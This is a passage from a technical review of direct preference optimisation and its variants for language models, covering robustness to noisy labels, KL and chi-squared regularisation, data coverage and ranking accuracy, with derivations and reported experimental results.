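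Their own loss, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(u) − ε ℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(u) − εu / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the true labels. Let ℓ(u) be the DPO loss on a pair with its true label. With probability 1 − ε the observed label is right, and the loss is ℓ(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it is reversed, and the loss is ℓ(−u) + εu/(1 − 2ε). The average of these two losses, weighted by their probabilities, is ℓ(u).

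Comparing cDPO's +εu with rDPO's −εu/(1 − 2ε) shows that the two corrections push in opposite directions. Suppose 80% of raters truly prefer y₁ but 10% of labels are reversed, so only 74% of the recorded labels favour y₁. With ε = 0.1, the optimal scaled margins are:

| Loss | Unlimited noisy labels | One label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | Infinite |
| cDPO | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Exact loss for flipped labels | 1.39 | Infinite |
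| rDPO | 1.39 | Infinite |

The correct margin is 1.39. Flipped labels reduce DPO's margin to 1.05, and cDPO's smoothing reduces it further, while rDPO and the exact loss recover the true value. With one label per pair, only cDPO has a finite target margin. rDPO makes the problem of infinite margins worse than DPO does, because its slope never gets closer to zero than −ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, the slope always keeps at least one fifth of its initial strength, however large the margin becomes.

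Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's shortfall in average reward is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

for n comparisons and a policy with d parameters. A flip rate of 10% multiplies the bound by 1.25 and a flip rate of 40% multiplies it by 5. The theorem covers log-linear policies when the reference policy covers the features well. It also assumes a known flip rate, which in practice developers would have to choose by validation.

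A single flip rate can't identify which labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a separate weight w between 0 and 1 for each comparison, and model the probability of its label as

w σ(u) + (1 − w) σ(−u)

A weight w of 1 gives the ordinary DPO loss, a weight of one half makes the comparison irrelevant, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. The method, RW-DPO, starts from a DPO fit and alternates between updating the weights and training the policy. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. The penalty stops growing at low weights, so the weight of a strongly contradicted label can fall to 0, which trains the policy in the opposite direction.

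This correction depends on the initial fit. If DPO has already memorised the wrong labels, the policy ranks those pairs as labelled, and their weights stay at 1. Pairs that the policy orders correctly also keep the full logistic loss, so their optimal margins are still infinite.

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how accurately any method can tell whether a single label was flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, even the best test that uses the true scaled margin u is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|u|), which is 20% for u = 1.39. Identifying every flipped label in a dataset of n comparisons requires margins of about log n, or 11 for 60,000 comparisons.

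### Training against the worst case

Distributionally robust methods minimise the highest loss that could occur if the data differed somewhat from the recorded dataset D:

minimise over π_θ: max over P near D of L_P(π_θ)

Here L_P is the average DPO loss under the distribution P. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the worst distribution may be irrelevant in practice, and that guarding against it can make training too conservative and slow progress on the actual data.

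Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to the label itself. Their worst case can move a fraction r of the probability from the recorded ranking of the responses to any other ranking. For two responses, the loss becomes

(1 − r) ℓ(u) + r max(ℓ(u), ℓ(−u)) = ℓ(u) + r max(0, u)

When u is positive, this is the cDPO loss with ε = r, so it has the same finite target when r is below one half. When u is negative, the recorded label already gives the higher loss of the two possible labels, so the loss is ordinary DPO.

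The loss also has a corner at u = 0, which matters when raters disagree. If a majority p of raters prefers one response, the optimal margin u satisfies σ(u) = p(1 − r) when p(1 − r) is above one half, and is zero otherwise. With r = 0.2, for example, a 60% majority gives p(1 − r) = 0.48, so the optimum keeps the two responses at their reference odds.

### Do language models overfit in this way?

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show that DPO is sensitive to label errors, though how sensitive depends on the kind of error. When Luo and colleagues flipped 10–30% of the labels in a fine-tuning experiment, DPO's quality fell steadily as the share of flips rose. RW-DPO's win rate did not fall, and was higher than that of DPO trained without the added flips, possibly because the original labels also contained errors.

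Wu and colleagues found a less consistent benefit from robust training. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four scored responses, and corrupted the training rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place. The table gives the average rank correlation with uncorrupted rankings on held-out prompts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) for DPO and two distributionally robust versions of it, TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO:

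| Model | Corrupted training rankings | DPO | TV-DR-DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | None | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.277 |
| 0.6B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.267 |
| 0.6B | Near-tie, 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.246 |
| 0.6B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.263 |
| 0.6B | Top-rank, 100% | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 8B | None | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 |
| 8B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
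| 8B | Near-tie, 100% | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| 8B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 |
| 8B | Top-rank, 100% | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 |

The robust versions helped the larger model when the labels were clean or the errors were mild, but not when the errors were severe. They did not consistently help the smaller model. Swapping near-ties did little harm to DPO, even when it affected every training ranking.

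Earlier experiments also found that DPO tolerates only limited noise. Chowdhury and colleagues added label noise to a film-review task and to Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. DPO's performance dropped significantly at high noise rates, and rDPO did better than both DPO and cDPO. Since rDPO pushes margins up harder than DPO, its advantage suggests that the bias from wrong labels mattered more in these runs than the lack of a finite target. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that estimate noise rates of 20–40% in preference data, and one result in which a 10% increase in the noise rate lowered DPO's win rate by up to 30%.

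Poor data used before preference training can also harm the results. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) included text from an untuned GPT-2 Large in the supervised stage and kept the preference data the same. DPO then achieved lower rewards for a given KL divergence, but the gap closed once the divergence exceeded about 10.

None of these results isolates the effect of infinite margins, because a wrong label does harm even when its margin is finite. Luo and colleagues report some indirect evidence that margins keep growing in practice. They found that a policy's margins grow as training sharpens it, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more comparisons as suspicious. They therefore divide the margins by a measure of their spread before updating the weights.

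A loss without a finite target can still improve a model. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, trained Mistral-7B for one epoch on Anthropic's preference data. Average accuracy on general benchmarks was 58.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 62.0% after DPO and 59.1% after IPO. They used the same learning rate for every method, so IPO's smaller gain may partly reflect slower learning.

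In two further experiments, Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on tasks unrelated to the preference data. One used HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and the other used mathematics problems. Preference training then undid part of what the model had learned:

| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% |
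| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

Jiang and colleagues say these losses overfit. Infinite margins are unlikely to be the main cause, because IPO has a finite target and still did slightly worse than DPO on both mathematics tests. Both methods constrain only the difference between two log ratios, so a policy can meet any target for that difference while its other probabilities move far from the reference. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the reference model with continued training on the supervised data, accuracy was 86.1% on HellaSwag, 67.1% on GSM8K and 16.0% on MATH.

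## Do the losses keep the model close to its reference?

A finite target margin like IPO's is a weaker requirement than a small KL divergence, and how much weaker depends partly on the loss but mostly on the data.

### The penalty inside each loss

Tang and colleagues separate two effects in the GPO loss by expanding f around u = 0, where training starts. To second order, the average loss over the dataset is

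E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ f″(0) β² E[ρ²]

Since f′(0) is negative, minimising the second term raises the margins in favour of the preferred responses. If f″(0) is positive, the third term is smallest when every margin is zero, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference. The average squared margin E[ρ²] in this term is the offline regulariser.

The balance between the two terms depends on the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|. Completing the square turns the expansion into an IPO loss whose β is the original β times this ratio. DPO's logistic loss has slope −½ and curvature ¼ at zero, so its ratio is ½. DPO with β = 0.2 therefore acts like IPO with β = 0.1 when the model is near the reference.

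If a fraction p of raters prefer y₁, the expanded loss is smallest at u = (2p − 1) divided by the ratio. Comparing this with the exact optimum shows how far the expansion can be trusted:

| Loss | Ratio | p = 0.6, expansion | p = 0.6, exact | p = 0.99, expansion | p = 0.99, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), Savage | ½ | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.96 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 2.30 |
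| Squared (IPO), truncated quadratic | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The hinge loss is linear up to u = 1, so its second derivative at zero is 0 and its second-order expansion there has no offline regulariser term.

The exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss, and the two agree when raters are nearly evenly split. With a single label, however, only the squared loss has a finite optimal margin. The ratio describes only the start of training. In summarisation runs with large β, Tang and colleagues found that the squared and truncated quadratic losses gave the lowest median KL divergence, followed by the hinge loss. The exponential loss behaved like the logistic and Savage losses, even though it has the same ratio as the squared loss.

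The expansion in u = βρ is accurate only when u is small. The large β in those runs keeps the policy near its reference, so ρ is small, but u can still be large. With β = 100, a margin of 0.05 gives u = 5, where the exponential and squared curves differ greatly.

### The same penalty on different samples

The KL divergence also acts as a squared penalty on log ratios. Write a(y) for log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)], so that the divergence is Σ π_θ(y) a(y). By the product rule, its gradient is

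∇KL = Σ a(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇a(y)

The second sum equals Σ ∇π_θ(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the first sum, ∇π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y), and ∇log π_θ(y) is the same as ∇a(y). Therefore

∇KL = E[a(y) ∇a(y)] = E[∇ ½a(y)²], with y drawn from π_θ

In the last expression, the samples stay fixed while the squared log ratio changes. So taking a gradient step on the KL divergence means sampling responses from the current policy and shrinking the squared log ratio of each one.

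The offline losses use margins, which involve two responses. For independent responses y and y′ from π_θ, the gradient of ½ρ² is (a(y) − a(y′))(∇a(y) − ∇a(y′)). The cross terms average to zero, because ∇a has mean zero under the policy, and the two remaining terms are equal:

E[∇ ½ρ²] = 2 ∇KL

Tang and colleagues state this result without the 2 because their derivation contains an extra factor of one half. This factor can be absorbed into β, so it doesn't affect their main point, which is that the KL penalty and the offline regulariser have the same form but average over different responses. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, while the offline regulariser averages over responses from μ.

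The offline regulariser can also be zero when the policy differs from the reference. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, E[ρ²] is twice the variance of the log ratio under μ, which doesn't change when every log ratio rises or falls by the same amount. Suppose the reference gives each of three responses a probability of one third and the dataset contains only A and B. The policy (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) has a margin of zero between A and B, so the offline regulariser is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.70. Tang and colleagues write that a zero regulariser means the policy matches the reference on every response μ can produce. That requires μ to cover everything the reference can produce. Otherwise the two policies only have to be proportional on the responses μ covers.

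### When the two penalties disagree

If μ is the reference policy and the trained policy has barely moved, the KL divergence is approximately ¼E[ρ²]. For larger changes the approximation can fail in either direction, as these two-response examples show:

| Reference | Trained policy | KL divergence | ¼E[ρ²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.60 |
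| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.76 | 0.024 |
| (0.999999, 0.000001) | (0.5, 0.5) | 6.21 | 0.0001 |

In the last two rows, training has moved half the probability to a response that the reference almost never produces. As that response becomes rarer under the reference, the KL divergence grows, but the offline regulariser shrinks because the response hardly ever appears in the data.

Tang and colleagues constructed a continuous example in which reducing the offline regulariser doesn't reliably reduce the KL divergence. The reference policy is a mixture of three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The behaviour policy is a mixture of three narrower ones with randomly chosen centres, and the trained policy is the reference shifted sideways by c. The regulariser and the KL divergence are both zero at c = 0. But between c = −1 and c = 1 the regulariser has several other local minima, some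 far from c = 0, so gradient descent on it can settle at a shift where the KL divergence is still large.

Preference training starts at the reference (c = 0), where the KL divergence and the offline regulariser, ½E[ρ²], move together. To see how long this lasts in a language model, Tang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter T5 model on human comparisons of summaries and recorded both penalties throughout training at several values of β. With a large β, both stayed small and rose together. With a small β, the offline regulariser grew quickly and tracked the KL divergence much less closely.

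In the range where the two quantities were correlated, ½E[ρ²] went from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is true in absolute terms, but both ranges span a factor of about 100. The levels may matter more. If the ends of the ranges correspond, the KL divergence was about ten times ½E[ρ²], whereas the small-step formula for data from the reference gives a ratio of one half. The policy seems to have changed much more on its own summaries than on the stored ones. The pattern was similar for all the losses, with slightly more variation in KL for the logistic loss.

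### How much the data must cover

Reinforcement learning theory describes this problem in terms of coverage, which measures how well the data represent the responses a policy may produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare the coverage that DPO and IPO need with the coverage that RLHF needs. They assume that the stored responses come from the reference policy. Global coverage with constant C means that every policy π under consideration satisfies

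π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C for all prompts and responses

If any distribution over responses is allowed, a policy can put all its probability on the reference's least likely response. C must then be at least the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for real text. C can be much smaller for a restricted policy class.

Without global coverage, a policy can fit the stored pairs perfectly and still fail. In Song and colleagues' proof, the reference produces only y₁ and y₂, never a third response y₃. Suppose the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low. Their difference is still right, so comparing them can't reveal the error, no matter how many comparisons there are. With β = 0.1, however, the error multiplies each probability by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% has to go to y₃, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the objective minus infinity. The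 same can happen with IPO.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the reference gave y₃ a probability of one in a billion, the KL divergence would be about 1.7. Nearly a tenth of the policy's answers would still be y₃, which no rater has seen. The proof shows that such a policy is among the minimisers, but not that gradient descent from the reference would find it.

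With global coverage, Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit rewards on the data. RLHF has a guarantee of the same form with a constant that only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The guarantee requires the learned rewards to lie between −R and R, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference on the learned objective, and its expected reward can be at most 2R higher, so

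KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

DPO has no such bound because its implicit reward is a log ratio, which can be arbitrarily large. RLHF would also lose its bound if the reward model's score for y₃ were unlimited.

The bound is loose, though. With a KL divergence of about 0.9, a policy can assign 10% probability to a response that the reference produces once in 220,000 samples, a 22,000-fold increase. Song and colleagues point out that probability ratios can be exponentially large even when the divergence is small, and that the error in the learned reward grows with them.

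The weakest useful requirement would be that the data cover a single good policy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) obtains a guarantee under this condition with a pessimistic method, which considers all the reward functions that fit the comparisons well enough and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. The paper also proves lower bounds showing that such coverage is necessary. Song and colleagues consider the method computationally intractable for language models and conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak to give RLHF the same guarantee.

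### Charging for the ratio itself

χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) achieves single-policy coverage with a one-line change to DPO. It adds a second divergence to the KL penalty. Writing z for π(y) / π_ref(y), the χ²-divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) (z − 1)²

If the objective is the expected reward minus β times the sum of the two divergences, the optimal policy satisfies

r(y) = β(z + log z) + constant

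The constant cancels in reward differences, as log Z does in DPO, so the χPO loss is the DPO loss with log z replaced by z + log z. This function, called the link, connects the policy's probabilities to the implicit rewards. The full method also clips the reward difference to a fixed range.

The extra z matters when a response becomes much more likely. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 10β higher than all the others. With the KL penalty alone, its probability grows about 22,000-fold, to 2%. Under χPO it grows only about 8.8-fold, because z + log z must rise by 10 from its starting value of 1. For responses that become less likely, z is small and log z dominates, so χPO behaves much like DPO. The logarithm also keeps every probability above zero.

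The χ²-divergence is a suitable penalty because it measures how much a policy can amplify errors in the reward. Let δ(y) be the error for response y. The average error over the policy's responses is E[zδ] over the reference's responses, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it:

|E_π[δ]| ≤ √(C(π) × E_ref[δ²]), where C(π) = E_π[z] = 1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

The first factor depends only on the policy, and the second is the error on the data. Suppose again that a policy gives half its probability to a rare response. If the reference probability of that response falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the KL divergence rises from 2.8 to 6.2, but C(π) rises from 250 to 250,000. Penalising χ² penalises the policy for how large its error could be. This has the same effect as pessimism but doesn't require a search over reward functions.

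With a suitable β, χPO's reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π by at most order √(C(π)/n), where n is the number of preference comparisons, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the policy class and the range of the rewards. The data therefore need to cover only the policy we hope to match. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the optimum of the new objective and that the implicit rewards are bounded. A bound on the implicit reward limits z almost directly under χPO's link, but limits only log z under DPO's.

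Other divergences lead to other links. The f-DPO family replaces the KL divergence with an average of some convex function of z over the reference, and the derivative of that function becomes the link. The table shows how much the link changes as z moves away from 1:

| z | KL (DPO) | χ² plus KL (χPO) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −3.2 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 11.3 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,006 | 0.69 |

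The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two. Its link never exceeds log 2, so once a response has become ten times as likely, further growth raises the link very little. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) reports that in earlier experiments with f-DPO, the ordinary KL divergence gave the best alignment results and Jensen–Shannon also did well.

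### Curvature and coverage together

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse the losses without deriving them from a reward. They treat training as ordinary loss minimisation and ask when a nearly minimal loss implies a good policy. Offline methods can't in general reach the optimum of online RLHF, so the paper measures the learned policy against a weaker benchmark. For DPO, this benchmark is the usual optimal policy if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the benchmark depends on the curvature of the loss and the coverage of the dataset.

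The curvature of the loss determines how tightly a small excess loss limits the error in the margin u. With the squared loss, an excess of 0.01 means that u is within 0.1 of its optimum, wherever the optimum lies. With the logistic loss, the same excess means that u can be off by up to 0.28 if the optimum is 0. If the optimum is 5, u can be anywhere from about 3.7 to 7.4, because the curve is almost flat there.

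Coverage then determines how much larger the error can be on responses the policy generates than on the stored pairs. If the policy makes some responses up to C times as likely as they are in the data, the mean squared error in the margins can grow by a factor of up to C², since each margin involves two responses. With C = 10, an error of 0.01 on the data could become 1. A loss with more curvature reduces the error on the data but does not change this factor.

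In a small summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss, as their analysis predicts. Removing the reference policy from the margin made the results slightly but consistently worse. They also treat early stopping and added cross-entropy terms as ways of shrinking the set of available policies, which can keep training from moving probability to responses that have no feedback.

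### Adding a regulariser explicitly

Song and colleagues propose a direct remedy for the missing KL penalty. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), minimises the DPO loss on the stored pairs plus λ times the KL divergence, which it estimates from fresh samples. The samples need no labels, so HyPO requires no reward model or value network, but the policy has to generate text during training. They compared it with DPO on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge:

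| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at both sizes and produced better summaries. Its KL divergence on validation prompts also stayed lower than DPO's when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09.

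Hu, He and Wipf object to this family of losses on different grounds, and Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) develop the objection in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They prove that when the reference policy is ideal for some prompts and poor for others, minimising one of these losses cannot improve the policy on the second group without making it worse on the first. The theorem covers f-DPO and all of GPO, including DPO and IPO.

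Suppose there are two possible responses, 80% of raters prefer y₁, and the reference already produces y₁ 80% of the time. The margin is zero at the start of training, and every loss in the family has a negative slope there, so training raises y₁'s probability even though it already matches the raters' preferences. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.94 under DPO and 0.88 under IPO.

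Whether this is a fault depends on what the ideal policy is. Hu and colleagues choose the one whose odds between any two responses equal the odds that raters prefer one to the other, which makes 0.8 the right probability here. A developer who wants the better answer as often as possible would prefer 0.94. The KL-regularised objective is also maximised at 0.94, so RLHF with a perfect reward model would fail the same test. The objection therefore applies to maximising a reward relative to a reference, whether offline or online.

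Hu and colleagues' second criticism, based on the same standard, is that DPO and IPO put all the probability on the best response as β approaches zero, whereas they would like the policy to approach the ideal distribution. They tested this with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a regularisation strength of 0.00001, DPO, IPO and the Jensen–Shannon version of f-DPO all converged to the first response. Their own method, EXPO, recovered the three probabilities.

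EXPO has two versions. The first minimises the average of

log(1 + π_θ(y_l | x) / π_θ(y_w | x))

plus λ times the average of −log π_θ(y | x) over responses from the reference policy. The first part is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference, and the second is a KL divergence with the two policies exchanged, apart from a constant. If the reference is already ideal, it minimises both parts, so training leaves it alone. The structure resembles that of SLiC-HF, which also combined a reference-free preference loss with a cross-entropy term.

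The second version works with preference probabilities. Let p_θ be π_θ(y_w | x) divided by the sum of π_θ(y_w | x) and π_θ(y_l | x), and let p_ref be the same quantity for the reference. The loss for one pair is

(p_θ − [λ p_ref + (1 − λ)])²

Its target, averaged over raters, is a weighted average of the reference model's preference and the raters' preference. The target is finite even when each pair has only one label. For example, with λ = 0.5 and a reference model that is indifferent between the two responses, the policy should favour the preferred response 75% of the time.

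Neither version replaces the ordinary KL penalty. The second depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so both responses can become less likely without penalty. The first discourages this because it trains on samples from the reference, but it penalises unusual and extremely unusual responses almost equally. If the policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a thousand samples, the exchanged divergence is 0.69. If the reference produces that response once in a million samples, the exchanged divergence is still 0.69, while the ordinary divergence rises from 2.8 to 6.2.

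Hu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on film reviews. Both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO when GPT-4 compared their responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. Win rates don't measure how far each policy had moved from its reference, so these tests are stronger evidence that the method is useful than that the explanation for it is correct.

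Early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) keep DPO stable in practice, but both limit which policies training can reach, and DPO's equivalence with RLHF assumes no such limits. Hu, He and Wipf also added the same weight penalty to DPO and to RLHF with a perfect reward in the three-response setting. The two methods produced nearly identical policies without the penalty, and the policies grew considerably further apart as the penalty increased.

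## Does a falling loss mean the model favours the preferred response?

A falling DPO loss means that, on average, preferred responses are becoming more likely relative to rejected ones, compared with the reference model. The policy can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and both can become less likely than they were before training.

### The margin starts from the reference

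Let δ be the log odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x). The margin is the change in δ since the start of training, so

δ_θ = δ_ref + ρ

Suppose δ_ref = −3, so the reference makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and suppose the true reward difference is 2β. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, the margin is the reward difference divided by β, or 2β/β = 2. The optimal policy therefore has δ = −1 and still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the reward difference is 0.2, so only 55% of raters prefer y_w, and this preference is too weak to outweigh the KL penalty. If the reward difference stayed at 0.2, a β below 0.067 would make the optimal policy favour the preferred response.

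*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* studies this problem through ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which π_θ(y_w | x) is at least as high as π_θ(y_l | x). The contextual preference accuracy of Wills and colleagues instead counts a pair as correct if δ has risen, so the optimal policy above is right by their measure but wrong by ranking accuracy. The ranking paper describes ranking accuracy as more practical because models sample text from π_θ, not from the ratio of π_θ to π_ref, but does not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

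### How well do tuned models rank pairs?

The paper computed ranking accuracy for published models on samples of 1,000 examples per dataset. Two of the model families, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, have versions from before and after DPO:

| Model | Anthropic test set | Anthropic, per token | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
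| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |

DPO barely changed the accuracy of either model. The first and third columns are below 50% largely because preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. The per-token columns correct for this by comparing geometric means of the token probabilities, but it is unclear how to sample text from these length-normalised probabilities.

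The paper also calculates an idealised ranking accuracy, which a model would reach if it optimised DPO or RLHF perfectly on the true preference probabilities. On AlpacaFarm, where several raters judged each pair, the median idealised accuracy for Zephyr across five values of β was 99%, or 98% when measured per token. Four tuned models fell short of the median by 19 to 59 percentage points.

These ideals are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, the calculation treated the preference as about 99.9% certain, but if 80% of raters prefer a response, four raters will all choose it 41% of the time. With β = 0.1, treating an 80% preference as 99.9% certain raises the optimal margin from 14 to 69, enough to reverse almost any ranking. The calculation also assumes that the model was trained on the test pairs.

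The paper's training runs avoid the second problem. They used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's preference data, with three random seeds each, and tracked the ranking of 1,000 training pairs. In a Pythia run, when the validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The training loss fell mainly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the model had begun to overfit.

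### How far must the loss fall?

The DPO loss at which a pair's ranking reverses has a simple formula. The reversal happens when the margin reaches −δ_ref, so the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most

log(1 + e^(βδ_ref))

With β = 0.1, every pair starts with a loss of 0.69 and a gradient weight of 0.50. At the point of reversal, the values are:

| δ_ref | Loss | Gradient weight |
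|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| −10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| −30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −47 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

A difference in length is enough to make δ_ref large and negative. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a preferred response that is 43 tokens longer than the rejected one has a δ_ref of about −30. In the Pythia runs, the pairs that were hardest to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

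The formula only translates a ranking into a loss, so it doesn't prove that DPO will stall. If every recorded label favours y_w, minimising the logistic loss will eventually reverse any ranking that puts y_w second, although the gradient may be very small by then.

A policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still favour the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that this happens when δ_ref is below −1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5, so if δ_ref is −8, a policy with zero loss has δ = −3 and makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. The hinge loss can also reach zero while the ranking is still wrong, for the same reason. The paper suggests choosing a target large enough for every pair or setting each pair's target according to its δ_ref.

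However, higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better text, because a policy can rank two stored responses correctly and still rarely produce anything like either of them. In the same paper, GPT-4 compared the model's responses to 500 training prompts with the reference's during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together while the weights were still close to their starting point. Further from it, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still going down.

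### Is the equivalence with RLHF conditional?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* draws a much stronger conclusion from the role of the reference. It claims that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if every pair in the dataset satisfies

δ_ref > −[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)] / β

This is the condition for the RLHF optimum to rank every pair correctly. For pairs that violate it, the paper defines the policies with δ_ref < δ < 0 as an undesirable solution space. These policies improve on the reference but still favour the rejected response. According to the paper, DPO can get stuck at one of them because its gradient weakens as δ approaches zero.

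The claim about different objectives doesn't hold under the Bradley–Terry model with known preference probabilities. The example above violates the condition, because −3 is less than −2. But if 55% of raters prefer y_w, DPO's expected loss is smallest at u = 0.2, which gives δ = −1, the same as for RLHF, so both methods rank the pair wrongly at their optimum. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves the same equality without any condition on the reference. This also agrees with the formula that the equivalence paper uses for DPO when deriving its remedy.

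To prove that the optima differ, the paper starts at the RLHF optimum, increases δ and shows that the loss falls, but it counts only the loss for the recorded label. In the example, moving δ from −1 to 0 lowers that loss from 0.598 to 0.554. But 45% of raters would give the opposite label, and the loss for that label rises from 0.798 to 0.854. The average loss over all raters rises slightly, from 0.6882 to 0.6894.

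DPO and RLHF differ when each pair has only one label, because DPO's optimal margin is then infinite. But this also happens to pairs that satisfy the condition, so the condition doesn't determine whether DPO matches RLHF. According to an appendix to the paper, RLHF would also favour the rejected response when the condition fails, and this is the correct trade-off for its objective.

The argument about weak gradients is also wrong for mild violations. With β = 0.1, the gradient weight in the example is 0.43 at the point of reversal, compared with 0.50 at the start of training. The weight at reversal depends on βδ_ref, not on whether the pair meets the condition. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the paper measured a standard deviation of 46.7 for δ_ref. A pair with δ_ref = −46.7 would have a weight of about 0.01 at reversal, so training does slow down for such pairs.

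The paper reports that 45.5% of the pairs in its dataset violate the condition. In that calculation, the reward difference divided by β averages only 0.20, so with β = 0.1 the average difference is 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.02 means raters choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. Such a small difference can rarely compensate for a negative δ_ref, so the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. A more realistic reward scale would lower the percentage of violations.

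### Adding a constraint on the ranking

Constrained preference optimisation (CPO), the paper's remedy, adds γ times the average δ over the dataset to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss for one pair is

−log σ(u − m), with m = γ [1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)]

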